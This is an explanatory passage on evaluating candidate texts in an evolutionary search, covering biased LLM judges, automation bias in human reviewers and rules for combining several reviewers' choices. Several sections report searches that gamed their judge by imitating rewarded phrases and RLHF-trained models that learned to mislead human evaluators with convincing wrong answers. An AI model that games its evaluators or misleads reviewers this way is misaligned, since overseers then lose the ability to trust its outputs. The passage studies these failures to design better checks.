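She could also type feedback, but the system may not follow it well. Four professional trainers tried the mode in which a person makes every choice and can add comments. They gave the system an average of 4.5 out of 10 for how accurately it responded to their feedback.

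People can also correct how the system makes variations and leave the scoring to a program. Grießhaber, Kimmich and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolbox for Improving Evolutionary Prompt Search*, did this in a search for prompts, where a program scored the prompts on 200 labelled examples. One step asked the model to list the differences between two parent prompts, but it also listed phrases the two shared, so the researchers added an instruction not to list similarities. They estimate that inspecting the outputs and revising the instructions takes about half an hour.

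Two revisions of one search algorithm improved results by an average of 1.67% across ten tasks, and a single revision of another improved them by 0.75%. These gains are small and may partly reflect random differences between runs. But the revised instructions apply to every later variation, while a pick affects only one candidate's descendants. If the officer notices after the first round that variations tend to lose legal details, she can add "keep every date and right that appears in the parent" to the instructions, which might help more than several careful picks.

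When no person was available, Grießhaber and colleagues had an LLM judge check whether each variation followed the instructions and ask for another attempt if it didn't. This improved average results by 0.34% to 0.97%, depending on the set-up. They also tried having people correct the outputs that the judge rejected, but this did not help consistently, and they left out the detailed results. This may be partly because a person who reviews only what the judge rejects can't catch the bad outputs it accepts.

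### Which writers a judge favours

LLM judges can prefer a text because of which model wrote it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used. Several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and picked the stronger one.

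After controlling for writing quality, Xu and colleagues found a bias against human summaries of 67 to 82% for the major models. They measure bias as the rate at which a model picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the other one, so a model with a bias of that size picks its own in roughly 84 to 91 pairs out of 100. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

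Models did not reliably prefer their own work to other models' work. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries, with a bias of 69% against Llama 3.3 70B and 28% against GPT-4o, but Llama and GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for their own. Telling the judge to ignore where a text came from, or adding the votes of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17 to 63% of its original size.

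Self-preference matters less when one model writes every draft, but it becomes a problem when the officer contributes her own text. Suppose she restores the paragraph about reviews by hand and puts her version back into the population. A judge based on the writing model may rank her version below a smoother draft that lacks the paragraph. A fixed requirement to include the paragraph, like the one for the dates, would protect it.

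In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found that different judges also tend to give higher scores to the same models' writing. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, making 414,000 evaluations in total. When the judges saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above a judge's average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below that average.

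Showing the judges the candidate's CV as well reduced the largest average advantage to 0.12 points. The choice of writing model could still change who got through. In the worst combination, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places to weaker candidates whose letters the judges liked better. About two more lost theirs through ordinary variation in the scores. The judges' own ratings of the CVs determined which candidates counted as stronger, and no human recruiter checked those ratings.

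The judges rewarded similarity to the job advertisement more than any other feature, and all nine rewarded it to some degree. Adding a second judge from another company therefore wouldn't necessarily correct the first one's preference. A shared preference like this could do more harm in a search than in a single round of hiring, because the search generates new letters from the favoured ones. The housing letter might match the wording of the criteria more closely each round without becoming any clearer to tenants.

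### Is a judge that agrees with people good enough?

The officer can calibrate the judge by comparing its verdicts with her own and adjusting its instructions until the two match. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a typical case. People scored 30 answers, and the researchers gave the judge 20 of them as examples and tested it on the other 10. Agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and the judge then scored all the remaining answers. Such calibration is worth doing, but ten test answers can reveal only common mistakes.

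Measured agreement also depends on what the judge is comparing. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 prompts, each with four responses. When used to pick the best response to each prompt, the judge achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picking that a perfect judge would have.

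Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. In the housing office, the judge and the officer might both give high scores to appointment reminders and low scores to letters about rent arrears. Their scores would then correlate well across all letters even if the judge chose at random among eight drafts of the same letter. In Landesberg's data, the correlation among responses to the same prompt was only 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs.

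Asking the judge to compare two responses directly worked much better. In a test with two responses per prompt, it raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Comparisons also helped the search from *AI Finds A Way* mentioned earlier, which had fooled its own reward model. They make better use of the judge's existing abilities but don't let it detect new kinds of fault.

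A judge that agrees well with the officer on ordinary drafts of a letter can still fail during a search for better drafts of the same letter. Suppose that one draft in 100 has a flaw that earns it a top score from the judge, such as repeating the words "clear" and "fair" from the criteria without stating the deadline. If the officer calibrates the judge on 30 ordinary drafts, there is a 74% chance that none of them has the flaw. If the search then produces 200 drafts in its first round, there is an 87% chance that at least one does, and selection then spreads the flaw to later drafts. The agreement measured during calibration could therefore be accurate for ordinary drafts but provide almost no information about the drafts that win.

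*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a search that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating phrases that the judge rewarded, although nothing in the record of earlier changes pointed to that weakness. The researchers had tuned a judge on ten cases, and it came to match those cases without matching human judgement in general. They also refined the instructions for a code-quality judge over six rounds, using 54 software projects that experts had labelled, and concluded that this approach had failed.

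Selection can cause trouble even without breeding. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges picked the best of 16 programs without a reference answer, and the picks were then tested to see if they worked. With a lenient instruction, judges based on Llama and Mistral greatly overrated the programs. After a one-word change made the instruction strict, the same judges rejected too many. An officer who rewords a calibrated judge's instructions should therefore calibrate it again. Having the judge solve the problem before reading the candidates also helped, provided it was able to solve it. For the letter, the judge could list the facts a tenant needs before it sees any drafts.

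The most useful calibration set would come from the search itself. The officer could mix the eight drafts the judge scored highest in the last round with eight ordinary drafts from the first, and read all sixteen without seeing the scores, which takes about a quarter of an hour. She should expect to agree with the judge less often about the high-scoring drafts, because they are closer in quality and some scored well by luck. A fault shared by most of the high-scoring drafts, but not by most of the ordinary ones, is much stronger evidence than this disagreement that the search has found a weakness in the judge.

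## Do reviewers notice when a highly ranked candidate is bad?

Often they don't, especially when the fault is a wrong fact in a well-written text. Suppose the housing officer's system ranks eight drafts, and the one in first place is also the best written. It contains this sentence (invented):

"You have 30 days to tell us about a change in your income, and 30 days to ask for a review if you disagree with your new rent."

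Tenants have only 14 days to ask for a review. A tenant who trusts the letter and asks on day 20 will be too late. The officer can't spot the mistake from the wording alone, so she has to remember the rule or look it up.

She might approve this letter because it is ranked first and she trusts the ranking. Relying too much on a machine's recommendation, and discounting evidence against it, is called automation bias. But she might also choose the letter if the screen showed no ranking, because it reads best. One deadline is simpler than two, so the mistake makes the letter easier to read. Hiding the ranking would reduce automation bias but wouldn't make the letter less appealing.

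### When a recommendation sways the reviewer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people catch errors in suggestions labeled as AI-generated. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables, one at a time, each with a suggested value for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and marked the value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They counted only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

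Participants judged about two thirds of those values correctly. This isn't far above the 57% they would have scored by marking every value as wrong. The share of errors they caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggested value | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong cell of the table | about 77% |
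| A value that broke the rules for what counts as emissions | 31% |

The wrong appeal deadline is most like a value from the wrong cell, since 30 days is a real deadline attached to the wrong action. But the participants had the table on the screen and only had to check one number. The officer is also reading for tone and clarity and may not have the rule open, so her chance of catching the error is probably lower than 77%.

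Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a suggestion. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. This group rejected fewer values, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. The paper's abstract stresses the missed errors, but the group's overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the other participants. The difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' age, attitudes and other factors.

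Reviews can be equally accurate but differ in how much harm their errors do. If the officer wrongly suspects a correct deadline, she loses a minute looking it up, but if she misses a wrong one, a tenant may lose a review. So the system should let her reject a draft without writing a correction.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more negative attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the most enthusiastic AI user in an office may not be the best person to do the final check.

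Offering half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. A larger or more attainable bonus might have helped, but the researchers also suspect that participants were already trying hard and that some tables were too difficult. People who saw three wrong suggested values at the start were no better at catching later errors than people who saw three correct ones.

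The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) compared decisions made with and without AI help in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease can each cause, alone or together. The clinicians treated the first three patients without help and the next six with an AI system that scored the likelihood of each cause.

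One group saw all the system's predictions. For the other, the system hid the wrong ones and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only decisions where the system was wrong or would have hidden its prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
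| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Hiding those predictions recovered 5 of the points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. With the predictions hidden, clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments, but they still left out more needed ones than they had without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed in advance that it wasn't.

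The hiding was also more accurate than any real system could achieve, because a real system has to guess which of its predictions are wrong. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct.

### Choosing between people with a biased recommendation

A recommendation may sway people more when they choose among candidates than when they check an emissions figure, because the choice, unlike the figure, often has no right answer. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job applicants for 16 occupations with the help of simulated language models, some of which favoured applicants of particular races.

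According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people who worked alone or with a neutral model chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. People with a moderately biased model followed its bias, whichever group it favoured. Those with a severely biased model chose the applicants it recommended about 90% of the time. Since participants showed no overall preference without the models, the recommendations almost certainly caused the shift.

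The severe bias was presumably the easiest to spot, yet people corrected only a little of it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people can't adequately identify and correct such biases.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had different results. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan. Some had no AI, while others saw grades from either a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" model, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned users of the generic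 model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because participants overrode it in favour of applicants they preferred. German and Italian participants each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

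The participants weren't following the models very closely, so automation bias doesn't seem to explain this. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. Someone picking at random between two applicants would agree with the model half the time. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) describes the overseers as having "largely ignored AI advice". People can therefore fail as overseers without deferring to the machine, because they can ignore a recommendation without finding what is wrong with it. The housing officer could likewise pay no attention to the ranking and still miss the wrong deadline.

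The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why agreement was about 90% in one and 55% in the other. The European participants did this kind of work for a living, saw a list of what the model favoured, and earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. Any of these could have made them more independent.

### Experts and familiar tasks

Automation bias seems to be weaker when experts do tasks from their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, although one of the nine seems to be listed twice. All four studies that found none tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the others used paid online workers, who may want to finish quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. The few studies that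 found automation bias in experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

This is a fair criticism of much of the research, including the emissions experiment, whose participants were online workers. But it doesn't apply well to the clinicians. They were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 95% of them practised hospital medicine, yet they lost 12 points of accuracy. The cases were on paper, though, and the clinicians might have been more careful with real patients. Physicians lost about 10 points and the other clinicians about 18, which fits the idea that expertise helps, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

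*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the United States military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

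When the algorithm gave the advice and the picture showed enough to settle the question, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, which is plausible but unproven because the groups differed in other ways. The public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the difference, but a short practice round is a rough measure of skill.

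The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because the advice was correct in only about half the trials, which would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct suggestions. It probably includes many trials in which the participant's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

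The housing officer is an expert on at least part of the letter. If she has handled rent reviews for years, she may see at once that "30 days" is wrong. She would be less likely to catch a mistake in the duty to report income changes within 30 days, because that duty is new. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely on AI more when they are tired from reading and when a case has no obvious answer. Both will probably be true in the later rounds, when the officer has read dozens of drafts and the remaining ones are hard to tell apart.

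### When selection favours convincing mistakes

Even without a recommendation, reviewers can make worse judgements if the process that produces the texts has favoured whatever wins approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provided early experimental evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models on two tasks, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

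In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

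The researchers used three training signals. The first was a model of people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The second was a model of people's judgements on this reading task. The third, used for programs, was whether the program passed the problem's two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

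| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. After the model was trained on judgements from the reading task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original ones. They were also paid more for correct verdicts.

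The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less and included more believable invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that the students looked for first. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's first test.

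Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Those models did become more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. So the problem came from rewarding approval, which could rise even when correctness didn't.

These results don't transfer directly to a search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The models were also small and are now old. The size of the effect could be very different for her, so she can't estimate it from Wen's experiment.

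The effect of selecting for approval does carry over when approval and correctness differ. A search that kept only programs passing the two easiest tests would also favour programs that pass those tests and fail others, even without any training of the model. The same can happen with letters. Suppose one draft in ten gives the wrong appeal deadline, and those drafts read better by one standard deviation on average because they give only one deadline. Suppose also that the officer judges the writing perfectly but doesn't check the deadline.

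| How she picks the best-written draft | Chance that it has the wrong deadline |
|---|---|
| Takes the only draft | 10% |
| Picks from eight | 27% |
| Picks from forty | 43% |

If the wrong drafts read no better than the others, the chance stays at 10% however many drafts she sees. So selection makes errors more common only when they come with something the reviewer likes, such as simplicity, confidence or good news. The calculation assumes that writing quality follows a bell curve, and one standard deviation is probably a large advantage to get from one simpler sentence.

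Choosing from a larger number of drafts also makes a convincing appearance weaker evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, set this out for scientific results. Their measure of evidence is the probability that a true result looks convincing, divided by the probability that a false one does. If each false result has probability γ of looking convincing, and someone independently makes m of them, the chance that at least one looks convincing is:

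1 − (1 − γ)^m

Suppose the officer mistyped the appeal deadline in her original request, so every draft has it wrong. With the illustrative numbers in *Phantom Evidence*, a wrong draft looks fully convincing 2% of the time and a correct one 90% of the time. If she sees only one draft, it is 45 times as likely to look convincing if it is correct than if it is wrong, so a convincing draft is strong evidence that the letter is right. If she picks the most convincing of 20 drafts and all of them are wrong, at least one will still look convincing 33% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 3. Drafts from the same model share many features, so 20 of them may count as fewer than 20 independent attempts, but picking the most convincing one still weakens the evidence.

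Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that polishing can't add evidence. Each rewrite works from the previous text, so it can improve the wording of the deadline without adding information about whether the deadline is right. That information has to come from the rule itself or from someone who knows it.

The overrated programs in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* came from selection without training, which shows that the problem doesn't depend on training the writer. But the judges were models, and people may fall for different mistakes.

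### How close the experiments come to a shortlist

The housing officer chooses among several generated texts. None of the six experiments with people had them do that.

| Experiment | What people judged | Who or what made the options |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | one suggested value, to accept or reject | the researchers, posing as an AI |
| Jabbour and colleagues | three possible treatments for one patient | standard medical practice |
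| Kahn and colleagues | their own first answer, after one piece of advice | the task, with two possible answers |
| Wilson and colleagues | several job applicants | not generated drafts |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | two applicants | real people in an earlier experiment |
| Wen and colleagues | one answer or program, as right or wrong | a language model |

The closest evidence comes from the hiring experiments, on how a recommendation affects a choice, and from Wen's experiment, on how selected text can mislead. None of them tested the effect of showing a label such as "ranked first" or "score 0.94" beside one of eight drafts. It would be surprising if such labels had no effect, but these experiments can't show whether the effect is larger or smaller than that of recommending a single answer.

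A shortlist may even make factual errors easier to catch. If seven drafts give tenants 14 days to ask for a review and one gives them 30, the officer can see that something is wrong without knowing which number is right. She loses this advantage if she picks the draft that says 30, because the next eight drafts will be variations on it and will probably all repeat the error.

### Remedies for the wrong deadline

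Hiding scores is easy and should reduce automation bias, but the clinical experiment suggests that hiding only some of them is risky. If the system shows scores for most drafts and leaves the doubtful ones blank, the officer may take the blanks as a judgment on those drafts. Hiding every score until she has chosen is safer. Even then, a score may have determined which eight of 200 drafts she sees, and in the example she would probably still pick the wrong letter because it reads best.

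Showing drafts in random order keeps the system's top-ranked one from always appearing first. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the order of labelling tasks affects people's answers, though those people saw items one after another, not side by side. Shuffling gives the advantage of a good position to a random draft, which is fairer over many letters but could still help the wrong draft in any single choice.

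**Judging before seeing the ranking** has more support. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies showing that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and that forming a view first can make their decisions more accurate. The cadets and the public all answered before they saw advice, which may be one reason they switched to wrong answers fairly rarely, but no group saw the advice first for comparison. Judging first could backfire for the housing letter, because the officer's own favourite is the draft with the wrong deadline and the ranking will seem to confirm her choice.

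**Planted faulty drafts** measure how often the officer misses errors. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend the equivalent for science: testing how often a result known to be false looks convincing. The office could take good letters, change one fact in each, and mix them among the real drafts over a few months. The system would have to record which drafts were planted so that it never sends them or generates new drafts from them.

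The faults need to resemble the ones a search might favour. If the planted letters contain misspelt words, the officer may catch nearly all of them and still miss wrong deadlines, just as participants caught 82% of slips in the emissions tables but only 31% of errors that required knowing the rules. The office would also need many planted letters. If the officer misses three out of ten, her true miss rate could be from about 7% to 65%, and even if she misses none, it could still be about 30%.

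Planting bad drafts may not make a reviewer more careful. In the emissions experiment, starting with three wrong values had no effect on how many later errors people caught. Telling the reviewer afterwards which drafts were planted and what was wrong with them might work better.

**An option to reject all the drafts** matters most when every draft has the same fault. Without it, an officer who notices in round 3 that all eight letters say 30 days still has to pick one. Rejecting them should take a single click, since people reject less when it means more work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people find errors and another correct them. The officer could flag a letter and leave a colleague or the model to correct it. But this option doesn't help with a mistake she overlooks.

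Checking facts separately from choosing style is probably the best remedy for the wrong deadline, because it works whether the ranking or the writing swayed the officer. None of these experiments tested it on letters, but comparing the letter with the rule makes the error obvious, while even a careful rereading of the letter may not reveal it.

The phrase check described earlier would reject this particular draft, since it doesn't contain "14 days". But the check would pass a draft that swapped the two deadlines and gave tenants 14 days to report income and 30 days to ask for a review. The checker therefore needs to compare each deadline together with what it is for:

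| What the tenant must do | In the letter | In the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Report a change in income | within 30 days | within 30 days |
| Ask for a review of the new rent | within 30 days | within 14 days |

A language model could fill in the middle column for all eight drafts in the first round and highlight any disagreement. Someone should fill in the last column from the rule itself, not from the officer's request to the model. Otherwise a mistake in the request would appear in both columns and go unnoticed.

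For the final letter, a person should fill in both columns, preferably a colleague who hasn't read the drafts or seen the ranking. A colleague's approval provides less assurance than it seems to if they have seen the same recommendation. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people can overstate quality when the same suggestion has influenced all of them.

The office can keep its best-written draft even if it fails the check. Someone can change the second "30 days" to "14 days", although the sentence will then need rewording so that tenants don't confuse the two deadlines. If the model rewords it, the colleague should fill in the middle column again, because the new version may contain another mistake.

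## Whose preferences count when several people choose?

Whose preferences count depends on the rule that combines the reviewers' choices. Suppose the housing office shows its drafts to the housing officer, a lawyer and an adviser who represents tenants. If each picks a different favourite, the system needs a rule for selecting which drafts to breed from. A single reviewer's choice would serve as the fitness function, but with three reviewers the function also includes the rule that combines their choices, so a different rule can lead to a different letter.

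### When every draft loses to another

In this invented example, draft A is the shortest, B is the most legally precise, and C explains the right to a review most fully.

| Reviewer | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | A | B | C |
| Lawyer | B | C | A |
| Tenants' adviser | C | A | B |

The officer and the adviser prefer A to B, the officer and the lawyer prefer B to C, and the lawyer and the adviser prefer C to A. So every draft loses to another by two votes to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, which can arise even when each reviewer's own ranking is consistent.

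If the office compares two drafts first and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result:

| First contest | Winner | Second contest | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The draft left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the winning letter, much as someone who controls the shortlist can.

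A cycle can also waste rounds of a search. *Feedback Descent* keeps one text at a time. If these three reviewers decided each comparison by majority in a similar loop, it could replace A with C, C with B, and B with something very like A. Each replacement would look like an improvement, so a rule that stops the search after several rounds without improvement might never apply.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules for such cases from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. One of them, maximal lotteries, gives each option a probability so that no other option or mixture of options beats the lottery on average. Here each draft gets a probability of one third. Few offices would choose a final letter by lottery, but in an early round the system could breed new drafts from all three and postpone the decision.

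### Voting on game ideas

Lanzi and Loiacono (2023), in *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models as Evolutionary Engines*, built an early system that let a group steer a search over text. A bot posted ideas for games to game designers on the messaging app Telegram. The designers rated each idea as positive, neutral or negative, and could not see other votes on it before voting. The votes were anonymous, which helps people vote candidly but makes it harder to find out later who supported what.

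The program kept a population of ten ideas. To choose a parent, it drew two ideas and took the higher-rated one. A language model usually combined two parents and always varied the result, for instance by changing the goal of the game. The new idea replaced the worst one in the population.

| Task | People | New ideas bred | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game, over four days | 27 active | 30 | 799 |
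| Minimalist video game, over four days | 31 active | 30 | 1,025 |
| Ideas for the 2023 Global Game Jam, in about a day | about 35 joined | 15 | far fewer |

In the board game task, most participants who answered a questionnaire liked a cooperative mechanic in which players keep an ecosystem in balance. None of the ideas in the first population included it. Participants also complained that many ideas were too similar and some were incoherent. Only 10 people answered the questionnaire for the board game and 13 for the video game. The third task went poorly, probably because people at a game jam prefer to brainstorm in person.

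The evaluation shows that a group can keep such a search running for four days. But Lanzi and Loiacono didn't compare the resulting ideas with ideas from random selection or from asking ChatGPT forty times, so it's unclear whether the votes improved them.

The paper also doesn't give the formula that turned votes into fitness, although the formula affects which ideas survive. If one idea gets ten positive and ten negative votes and another gets twenty neutral ones, averaging produces a tie. Counting only positive votes favours the first idea, and counting only negative votes favours the second.

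### Fitting one preference model to a group

The combining rule is even easier to overlook when a system pools everyone's comparisons and fits one preference model to them. The model treats disagreement between people as noise in one person's judgement, but it still applies a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry model with enough data and a separate utility for each candidate ranks candidates by Borda score, which is how often a candidate would beat a randomly chosen alternative.

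This rule tends to favour drafts that most people find acceptable over drafts that divide them. Adding a near-copy of a draft can also change which draft wins. Suppose three of five reviewers prefer draft A to draft B, so A wins 60% of comparisons. The model then writes B2, a slightly worse copy of B, and all five reviewers rank it just below B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now averages 70% because it beats B2 every time and A 40% of the time. B takes the lead even though no reviewer has changed their mind about A and B.

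A search produces many nearly identical drafts. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to drafts with many close neighbours. Someone still has to decide what counts as close. Most measures of wording would treat two letters that differ only in a deadline as very close, even if the deadline matters to the people choosing.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can lower average satisfaction. To illustrate their argument, suppose one fifth of a large group values draft A at 1 and every other draft at 0, perhaps because only A explains the right to a review. The other four fifths value A at 0 and the other drafts at 0.1, because they like a shorter letter slightly better. On average, A is worth 0.20 and each of the other drafts 0.08.

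If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with gaps in value multiplied by 5, the minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority picks it 38% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so it looks no better than the others even though it is worth two and a half times as much.

Gölz and colleagues proved that even with unlimited voters, if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average at this setting. Maximal lotteries achieve that guarantee, while Borda's guarantee is worse. These are worst cases, and a group whose members' preferences are about equally strong would lose much less.

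Asking each person for more information can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of voter a group contains. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) makes the related point that pairwise comparisons can hide polarisation. For example, if half a group ranks three drafts A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Only the first group has two opposed camps, and the office could detect them by asking each person for the worst of the three drafts, because nobody in that group would name B.

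Forced choices can misrepresent even one person's preferences. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model people who have several priorities. The lawyer, for example, might want the letter to be both precise and easy to read. Their results suggest that letting people say they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. A "can't decide" button would be easy to add to the housing system.

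### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment in choosing documents by group preference is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, typically of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the process went as follows:

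1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule chose a winner from the predicted rankings. The system did this four times.
3. The members ranked the four winning statements, and the same voting rule picked one.
4. Each member privately wrote a critique of that statement, and the system used the critiques to write revised statements.
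5. The members ranked the revised statements, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

This search has only two rounds, but the group writes as well as selects. People see just four of the 64 candidates in each round, so predicted preferences eliminate the other 60. The voting rule, the Schulze method, handles cycles by comparing the strength of chains of majority wins. In the housing office's cycle, all the majorities are the same size, so the method would still need a tie-break.

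Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by recruiting 439 people in 75 groups and making one member of each group the mediator. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, though people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

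Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the article's summary, they also rated the statements as fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements were fair summaries or included the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. Across three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement 64 to 68% of the time. In a separate test with 245 people, groups ranked revised statements higher when the system had received their critiques than when it hadn't.

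Agreement within groups also rose by about 8 points on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 100 (unanimity). It didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. People with the minority view made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to a measure based on text embeddings. People's own views still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

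Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age and ethnicity. This is evidence that the findings hold beyond volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, but the same team ran the assembly, so it isn't an independent replication.

Some critics object to making consensus the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues for AI that strengthens the human and relational side of deliberation. In response to this kind of concern, Tessler and colleagues say that a statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. That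 works for a report on public opinion, but a letter to tenants needs a single deadline even if its reviewers disagree.

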